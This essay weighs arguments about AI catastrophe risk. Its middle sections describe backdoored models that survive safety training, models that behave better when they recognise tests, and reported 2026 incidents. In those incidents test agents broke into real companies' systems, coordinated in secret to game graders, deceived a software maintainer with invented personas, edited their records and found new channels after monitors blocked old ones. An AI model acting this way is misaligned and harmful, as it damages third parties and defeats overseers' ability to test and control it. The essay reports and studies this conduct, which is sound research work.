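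Barnett and colleagues say that people will be able to observe and correct problems during the middle period. Someone who believes this would probably conclude from five quiet years that iteration works. But they would also see five quiet years if the systems had become good at hiding problems. A sceptic can avoid this mistake by naming an observation that would count against the view and that could be made before it is too late.

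Barak says that evidence favouring Yudkowsky and Soares could emerge over the next few years. AI systems might cross a threshold and begin to behave completely strategically, or somebody might find a way to keep increasing intelligence without more computing power. He would also worry if deception and collusion grew with ability faster than alignment methods improved. These are good tests, and the last one is already practical. None of them covers a system that successfully conceals its strategy. Barak seems to accept this, because he says that the effect of models' awareness of tests is one of the harder things to study.

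Narayanan and Kapoor claim that a dangerous system would fail on small tasks before anyone trusted it with large ones. A model that passed every ordinary check and then misused newly granted access would be strong evidence against them. This could happen while the damage was still limited, which makes their claim one of the more testable sceptical ones. Other sceptics say that limits in the underlying method will keep AI from becoming dangerous. The relevant evidence for that claim is what AI systems can do, which METR and others already measure.

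Sceptics can also be selective about evidence. Researchers who want to know what a more capable AI might do often have to put a current model in an artificial situation. When the model does something alarming, critics say the researchers engineered the behaviour, and sometimes they are right. But someone who dismisses every artificial test and also says there is no evidence from natural ones has ruled out any evidence that could arrive in time to act on it.

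### Models that know they are being tested

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, was once a theoretical worry. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published an experiment that measured the effect of this awareness. They looked for covert actions, such as breaking a rule and hiding it from the user, and trained two OpenAI models to reason about written principles against deception before acting. Across 26 evaluations, one of the models, o3, took covert actions 0.4% of the time, down from 13% before the training.

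Some of that large improvement is probably real, but the models often wrote in their reasoning that they seemed to be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers altered the reasoning to strengthen that belief, and more common when they weakened it. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from the models getting better at spotting tests.

Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it thinks a situation is real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects 30% of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 7%. If further training leads it to suspect 95% of them, the measured rate drops to 0.5%, even though the model behaves just as badly in real use. One of the researchers behind the OpenAI experiment warned under Barak's post that, by default, people should expect observed misbehaviour to fall to zero and everyone to mistake this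 for progress.

Later system cards, the reports that companies publish about new models, describe the same problem. Anthropic claimed that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that same month, was its most aligned model yet, and Barak thought the claim reasonable. According to the system card, the model remarked on being tested in about 13% of its conversations with an automated auditor. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with noticing a test, the model misbehaved more in some cases. In February 2026 the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that Apollo had seen so much evaluation awareness in early testing that it didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

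None of this proves that the models have hidden aims. A student who realises that a fire alarm is a drill will walk out more slowly than in a real fire, without meaning to deceive anyone. A test can also make a model look worse than it is, if the model misbehaves because it thinks the scenario is a game and nobody will get hurt. But the findings do make a clean test weaker evidence that a system is safe. Evaluation awareness makes good test results more likely when alignment will fail, which moves everyone towards the first row of the table above.

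Better tests should help for a while. Companies can build them from real tasks, or observe models in ordinary use, where there are fewer signs of a test. But a test has to resemble the situation it stands for, and a system capable of taking over the world would be very hard to fool with a fake opportunity to do so.

### Partial checks

Even without a superintelligence to study, researchers can test their detection methods, for example by deliberately planting a flaw in a model and seeing whether the usual methods remove it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. Training the models on examples designed to provoke the bad behaviour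 taught some of them to recognise the trigger more precisely, so they looked safer than they were.

The experiment showed that safety training can leave a hidden flaw in place and make it harder to detect. Because the flaw was planted deliberately, the experiment couldn't show whether such flaws arise on their own, or how often.

Researchers can also plant flaws in a model to test how well auditors find them. In 2025 another Anthropic team trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four groups to identify it. The three groups that could inspect the model's internals and training data succeeded. The fourth could only talk to the model, and it failed. This is encouraging for a company that examines its own model, but less so for outsiders who only have access to the product.

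With enough such trials, people could quantify how much to trust an audit. If auditors found all of 60 independently planted flaws, they could be about 95% confident that they would miss fewer than 5% of flaws of that kind. That estimate may not apply to other flaws or to more capable models, because people can plant only flaws they have thought of, in models that aren't yet capable enough to thwart the auditors.

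Researchers can also check predictions by comparing models of different sizes. Barak wants them to find out which alignment methods keep working as models grow, because a method that weakens steadily from small models to large ones will probably work even less well in the next. Both sides could then write down a prediction before a new model exists and check it afterwards, which they can rarely do now. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell tests from real use. Across 15 openly available models, the largest about 260 times the size of the smallest, they found that internal signs of this ability grew stronger with size in a regular way.

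A trend like that can give early evidence that a method is ceasing to work. But it can't show that a method that has worked so far will keep working once a system could win a conflict with its makers, because no model on the graph could do that. S.K. thinks the same limit applies to anything learned before that point, unless researchers come to understand how these systems work internally well enough to know what they would do. AI developers would then be in roughly the position of the physicists in 1945, who could skip the full test because they understood the material.

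## What the misbehaviour of current systems shows

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute each reported that AI agents being tested had attacked real computers or tried to deceive real people. None of the testers had intended this.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which each agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness. According to its technical report, OpenAI ran the test in what was meant to be a sealed environment, without its usual safeguards against hacking, to measure the models' full abilities.

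Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible. There were 198 that no model had ever solved, and agents assigned these tasks did most of the misbehaving.

Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days inside OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had worked out how to leave messages for one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 agents joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

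The agents attacked Hugging Face's systems to look for information that would help them fool OpenAI's grader, not to do damage. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks, but they believed that the grader would also check whether they had used the specified weakness. The attack was unnecessary even as a way of cheating, because the grader made no such check and would have given them full marks for the answers they already had.

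The agents still did harm. They ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset-processing servers, downloaded four private collections of code and copied some private data. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a news report from DeepLearning.AI, they could also have changed the company's private source code, but the company found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets.

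Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some wondered whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this manipulative. A more typical agent reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

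The transcripts behind these findings were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, even though the same model had taken part in the attack. They checked what they could by hand but couldn't rule out that the model had misled them.

### Breaches in other tests

Anthropic searched its own records after hearing about the attack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing firm.

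In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target, so it attacked a real company with the same name and got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. The model eventually recognised in each run that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. Early in the run, it had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then convinced itself it was in a simulation, partly because the year on the computers was 2026. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application, but stopped when it realised the target was real. Anthropic notes that its newest model behaved best, though three incidents in different circumstances are too few to establish a trend.

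The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, deliberately gave agents access to the internet in tests in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's real maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

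The maintainer refused, and AISI has identified no resulting real-world harm. But it says that the margin between success and failure was sometimes narrow, and that human vigilance determined the outcome. Mistakes in the instructions had led some agents to believe they couldn't solve the task within its intended limits. Others had everything they needed but went beyond those limits anyway. AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

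### How often it happened

| Tester | Runs | Runs known to have gone outside the test | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tens of thousands | About 700 | At most 3.5% |
| Anthropic | 141,006 | 6 | 0.004% |
| AISI | 122 | 10 | 8% |

The OpenAI percentage is based on reading "tens of thousands" as at least 20,000, and it covers only the attack on Hugging Face. None of these figures is a general rate of AI misbehaviour. Anthropic's total covers a large range of past tests, while AISI's comes from a single evaluation. The rate in AISI's evaluation also differed widely between models. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none.

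An average across runs is especially misleading when agents influence one another. Most of OpenAI's agents never found the message board, but of the 533 that were active on it while the attack was growing, over 90% quickly joined in. So a behaviour can be rare across all runs and still involve hundreds of agents at once.

### Staged tests, faulty tests and ordinary use

In a staged test, researchers invent a situation to see what a model will do. Yudkowsky and Soares cite one from Anthropic in which several models chose to kill a fictional person to preserve themselves. Such a result shows that a model can produce the behaviour, but not how often a similar situation would arise in real life or whether the model would act the same way if it didn't suspect a test.

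The incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI reported are better evidence of danger because the victims were real and not part of a scripted test. They are weaker evidence about the models' aims where the models believed that everything was simulated, since harm done under that belief doesn't show a wish to cause real harm. But this doesn't apply to Opus 4.7, which carried on after recognising a real company, or to the many OpenAI agents that knew Hugging Face was off limits.

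OpenAI's report contains some evidence that hacking exercises, which are designed to make a model attack things, aren't the only cause of this behaviour. In May, two months before the intrusion, agents in training couldn't reach the files they needed for routine work such as completing a spreadsheet. One tried to break through to the internet. Another left a note in shared storage that read, "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" In another training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no setting for this. The agent took administrator control of its computer and changed the time anyway, and the training process rewarded it.

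Ordinary use looks better so far. AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. OpenAI found that giving its models the instructions and software that customers of its coding product get could reduce their tendency to break into outside systems during ExploitGym to less than 1% of its previous level. The result is encouraging but preliminary, and it comes from the company that sells the product. Even at a hundredth of the previous rate, there would be just as many incidents if customers ran such agents on a hundred times as many difficult tasks.

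Yudkowsky and Soares list harms from ordinary use, including ChatGPT flattering its users after an update, Grok's antisemitic posts and chatbots that drew people into delusions. All of these can hurt people, but none involves an agent breaking out of the limits its owner set.

### Warning sign or engineering failure?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in a personal capacity on her blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack on Hugging Face was "a major warning shot, and might be the last one we get". The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* lists the attack among the documented signs that people could lose control of AI systems. Its warning scale runs from normal operation to a fundamental failure of control.

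Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, disagrees with this account. She says OpenAI neglected "very basic engineering practices" that would have prevented the attack. In her view, talk of the models' autonomy or intent lets the company avoid responsibility while making its products look extremely powerful. Lawfare similarly describes how the breach became a kind of product demonstration, but doesn't suggest that OpenAI arranged it. Haggstrom's *Going rogue* quotes the cybersecurity professor Oli Buckley, who blames the people who designed the test rather than an AI that "wanted to hack something".

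Khlaaf has a strong case that OpenAI could have prevented the attack. On 27 June one of its monitoring tools raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to agents that were using shared software as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents overloaded the software and crashed it. OpenAI replaced it, erased the messages, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day agents had found new ways to leave messages.

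That last detail is a problem for anyone who expects developers to repair AI the way engineers repair other technologies. An AI system can respond to a fix by finding another way to misbehave, while a bridge doesn't react to having a crack welded. Security engineers are used to opponents who try another method when one is blocked, but the opponent is usually an outsider, not the product they are testing.

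Weak security made it possible for the agents to reach Hugging Face, and OpenAI thinks its training was part of the reason they tried. The company had sometimes rewarded agents that got results by cheating or by probing systems they weren't supposed to touch, and such behaviour became more common as training went on. It had also taught its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes they carried this habit over to situations where no official tool was available.

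The agents aimed to pass the test, by forbidden means if necessary. Their developers hadn't intended that aim, which is enough to count as misalignment. There is no sign that the agents sought power for its own sake. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

The way the agents helped one another is harder to explain as simple cheating. Some deliberately ruined their own chance of passing so that others could learn how the grader worked. Many of them had little time left or thought they had already failed, so they often gave up little. But an agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to do this. OpenAI had wanted its models to cooperate, but not to help one another work out how they were graded.

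Anthropic's incidents fit the engineering explanation better. The company saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own and calls the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". That description seems fair for the research model that stopped, but it is rather generous to Opus 4.7.

### Alien or human?

Yudkowsky and Soares think that present misbehaviour shows AI systems steering in "alien directions that only mostly coincide with helpfulness". Their evidence includes Grok's posts about Hitler, a Claude model that cheated on coding tasks and another that resorted to blackmail in a test. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this is "distinctly human, not alien", since Hitler was human and people have always cheated and blackmailed one another. They also argue that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans, as Yudkowsky and Soares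 seem to because they seem to favour making humans more intelligent, should accept superintelligent AI that is morally similar to humans.

The Hugging Face transcripts give them less support than first appears, because models learn to write from human text and would probably describe almost any motive in human terms. Agents greeted the message board with "OH MY GOD!", put pressure on reluctant volunteers and excused themselves by pointing out that everyone else was doing it. Ann Dooms, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, criticised interpreting agents in human terms after the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described them as a series of "AI civilisations".

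The agents' behaviour was less familiar. Few people would wreck their own exam so that strangers could cheat in theirs. If 700 people had joined a burglary that many of them admitted was wrong, at least one would probably have warned somebody.

How bad the outcome could be depends less on whether an AI's motives are human than Barnett and colleagues suggest. A superintelligence with the motives of a cruel person, such as Hitler (their own example), could be catastrophic. They answer that such behaviour is rare in AI, as it is in people. That rarity is less reassuring for copies of one model that can persuade one another than it is for independent individuals.

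The reasons AI systems misbehave matter for predicting their behaviour. If they misbehave for the same reasons people do, developers can use remedies that work on people, such as removing temptations and not rewarding cheating. If the systems' motives are alien, those remedies might work in familiar situations but fail in new ones.

Barnett and colleagues expect AI to be fairly predictable because "You do get what you train for." OpenAI's findings fit this, since it rewarded cheating and got models that cheated. But it discovered how much cheating it had rewarded only when it looked back after the attack. This fits Yudkowsky and Soares's earlier claim that there would be no simple relationship between what developers think they are asking for and what a system learns to do. Both sides can therefore claim the same evidence, but a predictable link between training and behaviour helps developers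 only if they know what they are rewarding.

The two sides also disagree about models that behave bizarrely when given strange inputs designed to make them misbehave. Yudkowsky and Soares think this shows how a smarter AI might behave in an unfamiliar environment. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect that a superintelligence would encounter many inputs chosen by an adversary. That looks optimistic given AISI's report, in which an agent planted hidden instructions where it thought other AI systems would read and obey them.

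### Harm without loss of control

These incidents show that systems with obvious limits can do serious unintended harm, partly because of those limits. OpenAI's agents attacked a company because they had misunderstood how they would be graded, and Mythos 5 released malicious code because it didn't believe the year was 2026.

The misbehaviour of current systems hasn't disproved the claim that they can't cause a catastrophe. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an assessment led by Yoshua Bengio, judged that present systems cannot cause a loss of human control, and the later attack on Hugging Face doesn't show otherwise. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) calls the attack an early case of AI that has "gone rogue", but points out that the agents never copied themselves out of OpenAI's computers. They could therefore run only as long as those computers ran them.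 The attack faded after many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because an outside process had ended their runs.

To escape human control, a system would have to keep running when its owners wanted it to stop, hide from people looking for it and withstand attempts to regain control. The agents showed little sign of trying to do any of this. They put a lot of work into falsifying their records, but did so to fool an automatic grader. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that the agents were trying to hide from people.

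Some of the reasons for confidence look weaker now. A single agent tends to fail at a long plan because its mistakes add up and it runs out of time. These agents repeated one another's experiments and passed their notes to successors, and Wijk and colleagues think that together they achieved things no single agent of similar ability could have. Being able to switch a system off also helps little if people don't know they need to. OpenAI's monitoring raised the decisive alarm on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had locked the agents out.

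It is also unclear how much worse the agents might have behaved. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to examine whether the agents would have done something more severe in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs produced the behaviour. Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI covered neither question.

Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that a dangerous system would show signs of danger on small tasks before anyone trusted it with large ones. OpenAI's agents showed such signs in May, in tasks involving spreadsheets and missing files. One of the company's teams noticed some of them at the time, but OpenAI did not prevent the attack in July.

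## Whether a probability of catastrophe can be estimated

The attack on Hugging Face should probably make people somewhat more worried about AI, but nobody can say by how many percentage points. Some people have still estimated the risk. According to Axios, Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should ignore estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe. They say these estimates have no good basis, yet the policies people want to base on them would restrict what everyone else may do. They don't object in principle to giving probabilities to events that have never happened.

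### Where a probability can come from

Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways to convince a sceptic that a probability is right. A forecaster can count how often similar events happened in the past, as a car insurer does. A forecaster with a reliable model of how something works can calculate the probability, as a poker player does with the odds of drawing a card. Otherwise the forecaster can only offer a personal judgement and ask people to trust it.

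Asteroid impact is one of the few extinction risks whose probability can be estimated from both observed events and physical calculation. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and they use the relation between an asteroid's size and how often asteroids of that size hit to estimate the frequency of impacts larger than any they have seen. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin farming worldwide.

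Any estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe rests on personal judgement, because there are no past superintelligences to count and no theory predicts what one would do. Some researchers have tried to calculate when human-level AI might arrive by assuming it needs about as much computation as a human brain. Even if that assumption were right, nobody could infer from it whether people would lose control of that AI.

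Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record does not show that a forecaster can estimate very small probabilities. In their thought experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. When the true chance is one in a million, that forecaster is wrong by a factor of 10,000. But if the events' true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasters differ on only one event in 100. Under the logarithmic score, a standard way to grade forecasts, their averages differ by roughly 0.01², or 0.0001, a difference easily obscured by luck. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show which forecaster was better.

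That result depends on mixing rare events with ordinary ones. Suppose the forecaster gave 1% to each of 300 unrelated disasters and none of them happened. If 1% were right, the chance of seeing no disasters would be only about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So researchers wouldn't need a hundred million questions to find out whether a forecaster generally exaggerates small risks, but they still wouldn't know whether the forecaster was any good at judging AI. As Narayanan and Kapoor say, a superb record on elections is no reason to believe a forecaster who predicts that aliens will land within a year.

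They also suspect that published figures are too high. People who find AI terrifyingly powerful are more likely to go into AI safety. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that then happens, so a forecaster who is unsure does better to guess high. They acknowledge reasons for guessing too low, but find them less persuasive.

### Which past cases count?

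Choosing a reference class takes judgement even in ordinary politics. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, gives the example of Greece, which many people expected to leave the eurozone in 2015. No country had left before, but a forecaster could treat an exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency, and look up how often those happen.

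Scott Alexander told Cowen that estimates for AI are very different depending on the reference class. No major invention has ended humanity, but more intelligent species have tended to displace less intelligent ones.

The first class gives a low figure, but not an exact one. A common rule of thumb for an event that hasn't happened in n attempts, called Laplace's rule of succession, gives the next attempt a probability of:

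1 / (n + 2)

The estimate is about 1% with 100 major inventions and about 0.1% with 1,000, so it depends on which inventions count as major. The fact that no invention has killed everyone so far is also less reassuring than it looks, because nobody would be alive to record one that had.

The reference class of smarter species also has problems. Mammoths and Neanderthals disappeared after modern humans arrived, but rats and pigeons have thrived. AI systems also differ from a species that evolved separately and then entered our habitat, because people build them and can choose not to.

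Choosing a reference class requires deciding whether the most important thing about AI is that people invent it or that it could become smarter than they are. The two sides already disagree about this, so I don't think a base rate can settle their dispute.

### Is the risk of AI catastrophe "speculative"?

Narayanan and Kapoor gave no probabilities of their own in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, but they distinguished speculative risks, which research might show to be zero, from other risks. The asteroid YR4 was a speculative risk. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. It was already on course to either hit or miss, and the 2% came from imprecise measurements. Better measurements then settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor think nuclear war is different because it depends on decisions that nobody has made yet, which measurements can't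 reveal.

They group catastrophic misalignment with the asteroid because the paper-clip scenario rests on assumptions that research might show to be false for real AI systems.

AI Futures Project replied that the distinction is incoherent, since no one has an objective probability of nuclear war either. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or lower, and a quarter put it at 40% or higher. In another exercise, two groups of skilled forecasters differed by a factor of ten on the yearly risk of dying in one. There has been one nuclear conflict in 80 years, but that base rate would be useless if Vladimir Putin announced that he was starting a nuclear war. Some of the uncertainty about war also concerns facts that already exist, such as whether Xi Jinping plans to invade Taiwan soon.

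The point about Taiwan seems right to me, and it means that nuclear war is partly a speculative risk too. The disagreement among forecasters is weaker evidence, because people can disagree about a risk whether or not research could remove it. Forecasters also disagree far more about AI than about nuclear war. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction from AI ran from 0.25% to 12%, a 48-fold range, compared with 2.5-fold for nuclear war on Metaculus. AI Futures Project accepts that AI is the harder case and calls this a difference of degree, but the difference is large.

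Calling a risk speculative doesn't make it smaller. An impact by the asteroid 2024 YR4 was speculative, but a 2% chance of one was still a very good reason to keep observing it.

### The numbers people give

The surveys are easy to misquote because they asked different people about different events. AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research group, has run the biggest ones. According to its *FAQ*, it surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023 it got answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. It asked some of them for the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5%. It asked others for the chance that people's inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%. The second event is narrower, so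 it can't be more likely than the first, and the wording alone seems to have moved the answer by several points.

Narayanan and Kapoor dismiss this survey, partly because researchers who worry about AI may be more willing to fill it in. AI Impacts found similar response rates across most of the groups it compared, but the researchers who responded could still have been more worried than those who didn't.

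Participants in the 2022 tournament spent months on the questions and had a financial incentive to persuade one another. By the end, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports newer figures, collected between 19 May and 10 June. The experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. They gave one estimate for a world in which AI remains a capable assistant, and another for a world in which, by 2030, it can match or beat the best people at both mental and physical work.

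| Who answered | When | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, no deadline | 5% |
| People working on existential risk | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | 25% |
| AI experts | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100, if progress is slow | 2% |
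| AI experts | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100, if progress is rapid | 10% |

The 25% figure comes from 59 people who were about to attend a summit on existential risk. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Most people who thought the risk was tiny would have chosen another career, so it mainly reflects the views of people who had already decided to work on the problem.

The last two rows are conditional, and quoting the 10% without saying that it assumes rapid progress would be misleading. Someone who gave rapid progress a 25% chance and slow progress a 75% chance would get an overall figure of 4% (0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%). The median expert gave a catastrophe of that size from any cause a 15% chance by 2100 if progress is rapid. The experts and superforecasters thought smaller disasters were far more likely, with medians of 62% and 70%, respectively, for an AI-driven event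 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050.

### What happened when the two sides talked

People may disagree this much because they haven't heard each other's arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to fix that in April and May 2023. Over eight weeks, 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who weren't read, wrote forecasts and argued online and by video. The worried participants were all specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

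The study asked participants to estimate the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. It defined this more narrowly than most people do, as either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below a million, or the world economy tiny, for at least a million years. A permanent AI dictatorship wouldn't count if billions of people survived and the economy didn't collapse.

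The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI after GPT-4. The arguments themselves therefore changed people's minds even less than the shift in medians suggests. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why they still disagreed. The study later appeared in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), with a subtitle that mentions the limits of this method.

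The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The agents that attacked Hugging Face never copied themselves out of OpenAI's computers, so they only partly match what that question describes. Economic effects and most measures of AI ability were poor cruxes, though people often argue about them.

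It's a little unfair to be disappointed by that. As the researchers point out, if some question could be expected to bring two people's views much closer together, their views would probably be closer already.

Both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work. Their forecasts were also surprisingly close when the researchers asked about the next thousand years and included severe harms short of extinction, such as half of humanity dying or people becoming miserable. The sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. Much of their disagreement is therefore about timing. The median worried participant expected AI to displace people as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

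The remaining disagreement was about how often AI systems would develop deadly goals, how hard it would be for them to kill everyone and how well society would respond. The sceptics' underlying premise was that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group reasoned from what happened to large mammals when people arrived. Alexander compared much the same two base rates, and neither group gave up its own in eight weeks of discussion.

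### Multiplying a chain of steps

The worried participants also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many logical steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments were useful for predicting the future.

Sceptics have good reason to doubt estimates of the probability of catastrophe, because small errors in each step of an argument compound. If ten steps each have a 95% chance of being true, given the ones before, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. If the forecaster was a bit overconfident and each step deserved 80%, the chance is about 11%. People also tend to find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, although each extra detail is another thing that could be false.

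But chains can make a risk look too small as well. Suppose a catastrophe requires five things to go wrong and each has a 60% chance. Multiplying them gives about 8%, which is correct only if the steps are independent. They might all depend on one underlying fact, such as whether alignment is hard. Say there is a 50% chance that it's hard, in which case each step has a 90% chance, and otherwise each has a 30% chance. Each step still has a 60% chance overall, but the total is now:

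0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.3⁵ ≈ 30%

A forecaster avoids this mistake by asking how likely each step is if all the earlier ones have already happened, and most people find it hard to imagine that situation properly. The forecaster also has to include the probability of reaching disaster by other routes.

The choice of which outcome to write as a chain matters even more. Someone could just as easily list five things that must all go *right* for humanity to survive, give each a 60% chance, multiply them and conclude that the chance of doom is 92%. If all five steps were needed for catastrophe instead, the same 60% figures would put it at 8%. I'm suspicious of any long chain whose author hasn't tried writing it the other way round.

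### The case for giving numbers anyway

Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus and before that at the Forecasting Research Institute, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor within weeks. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) points out that people who refuse to give probabilities still make claims about the future, but in vaguer words. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, write about policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", and readers will interpret "negligible" very differently.

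She thinks probability estimates are most useful when they change. In December 2021, days after Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023, its forecasters gave an invasion a 34% chance. That rose to 45% by 28 January and 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February. This is an impressive case for forecasting, but the forecasters knew of many earlier invasions, could watch troops gathering at the border, and found out within weeks whether they were right.

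Numbers also make mistakes easier to find. In one of Hickman's own examples, a sceptic puts the risk from AI at one in a million, sees a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and would raise the estimate to one in a thousand if such an attack happened. These figures can't all be right, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk contributes one in 100,000 by itself, which is ten times the sceptic's total. The mistake would have been hard to notice if the sceptic had said "very unlikely", "unlikely" and "somewhat more worried" instead.

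The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks many arguments over these numbers are misunderstandings. Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty that can't be given a well-founded probability. In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, Ngo (2023) uses the term for the chance that one's whole picture of the world is missing something. He gives the example of someone in the early 1800s trying to predict the fastest-moving science of 2023. Even if they had carefully divided their probability among all the sciences they could think of, they would have left out computer science.

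Some people report the probability that their own model of the world implies, without adjusting for the chance that the model is wrong. Others, who follow what Ngo calls Knightian norms, make that adjustment before they speak. When someone from the first group gives a 90% chance of catastrophe, someone from the second hears a claim to see the future with superhuman clarity. They then argue about whether anyone could know such a thing and never discuss the reasons for expecting catastrophe. Ngo would prefer the first person to say "I see vanishingly few plausible paths by which we survive". The second person can discuss that statement whether they take it to suggest a risk of 10% or 90%.

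The two habits can produce very different figures from the same beliefs. If a person's model implies a 90% risk, but they think there's a 40% chance that the model is badly wrong and would fall back on 10% in that case, the weighted average is 58%. Someone replying to Ngo objected that averaging lowers the estimate only if the fallback is lower than the model's figure. A person whose fallback was also 90% would stay at 90%, however little they trusted their model.

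### What a stated 10% means

Someone who puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10% can't consistently call the risk negligible. They should also change the number when they learn something relevant, which lets other people see what they count as evidence. The number isn't an observed frequency, because there are no comparable cases to count.

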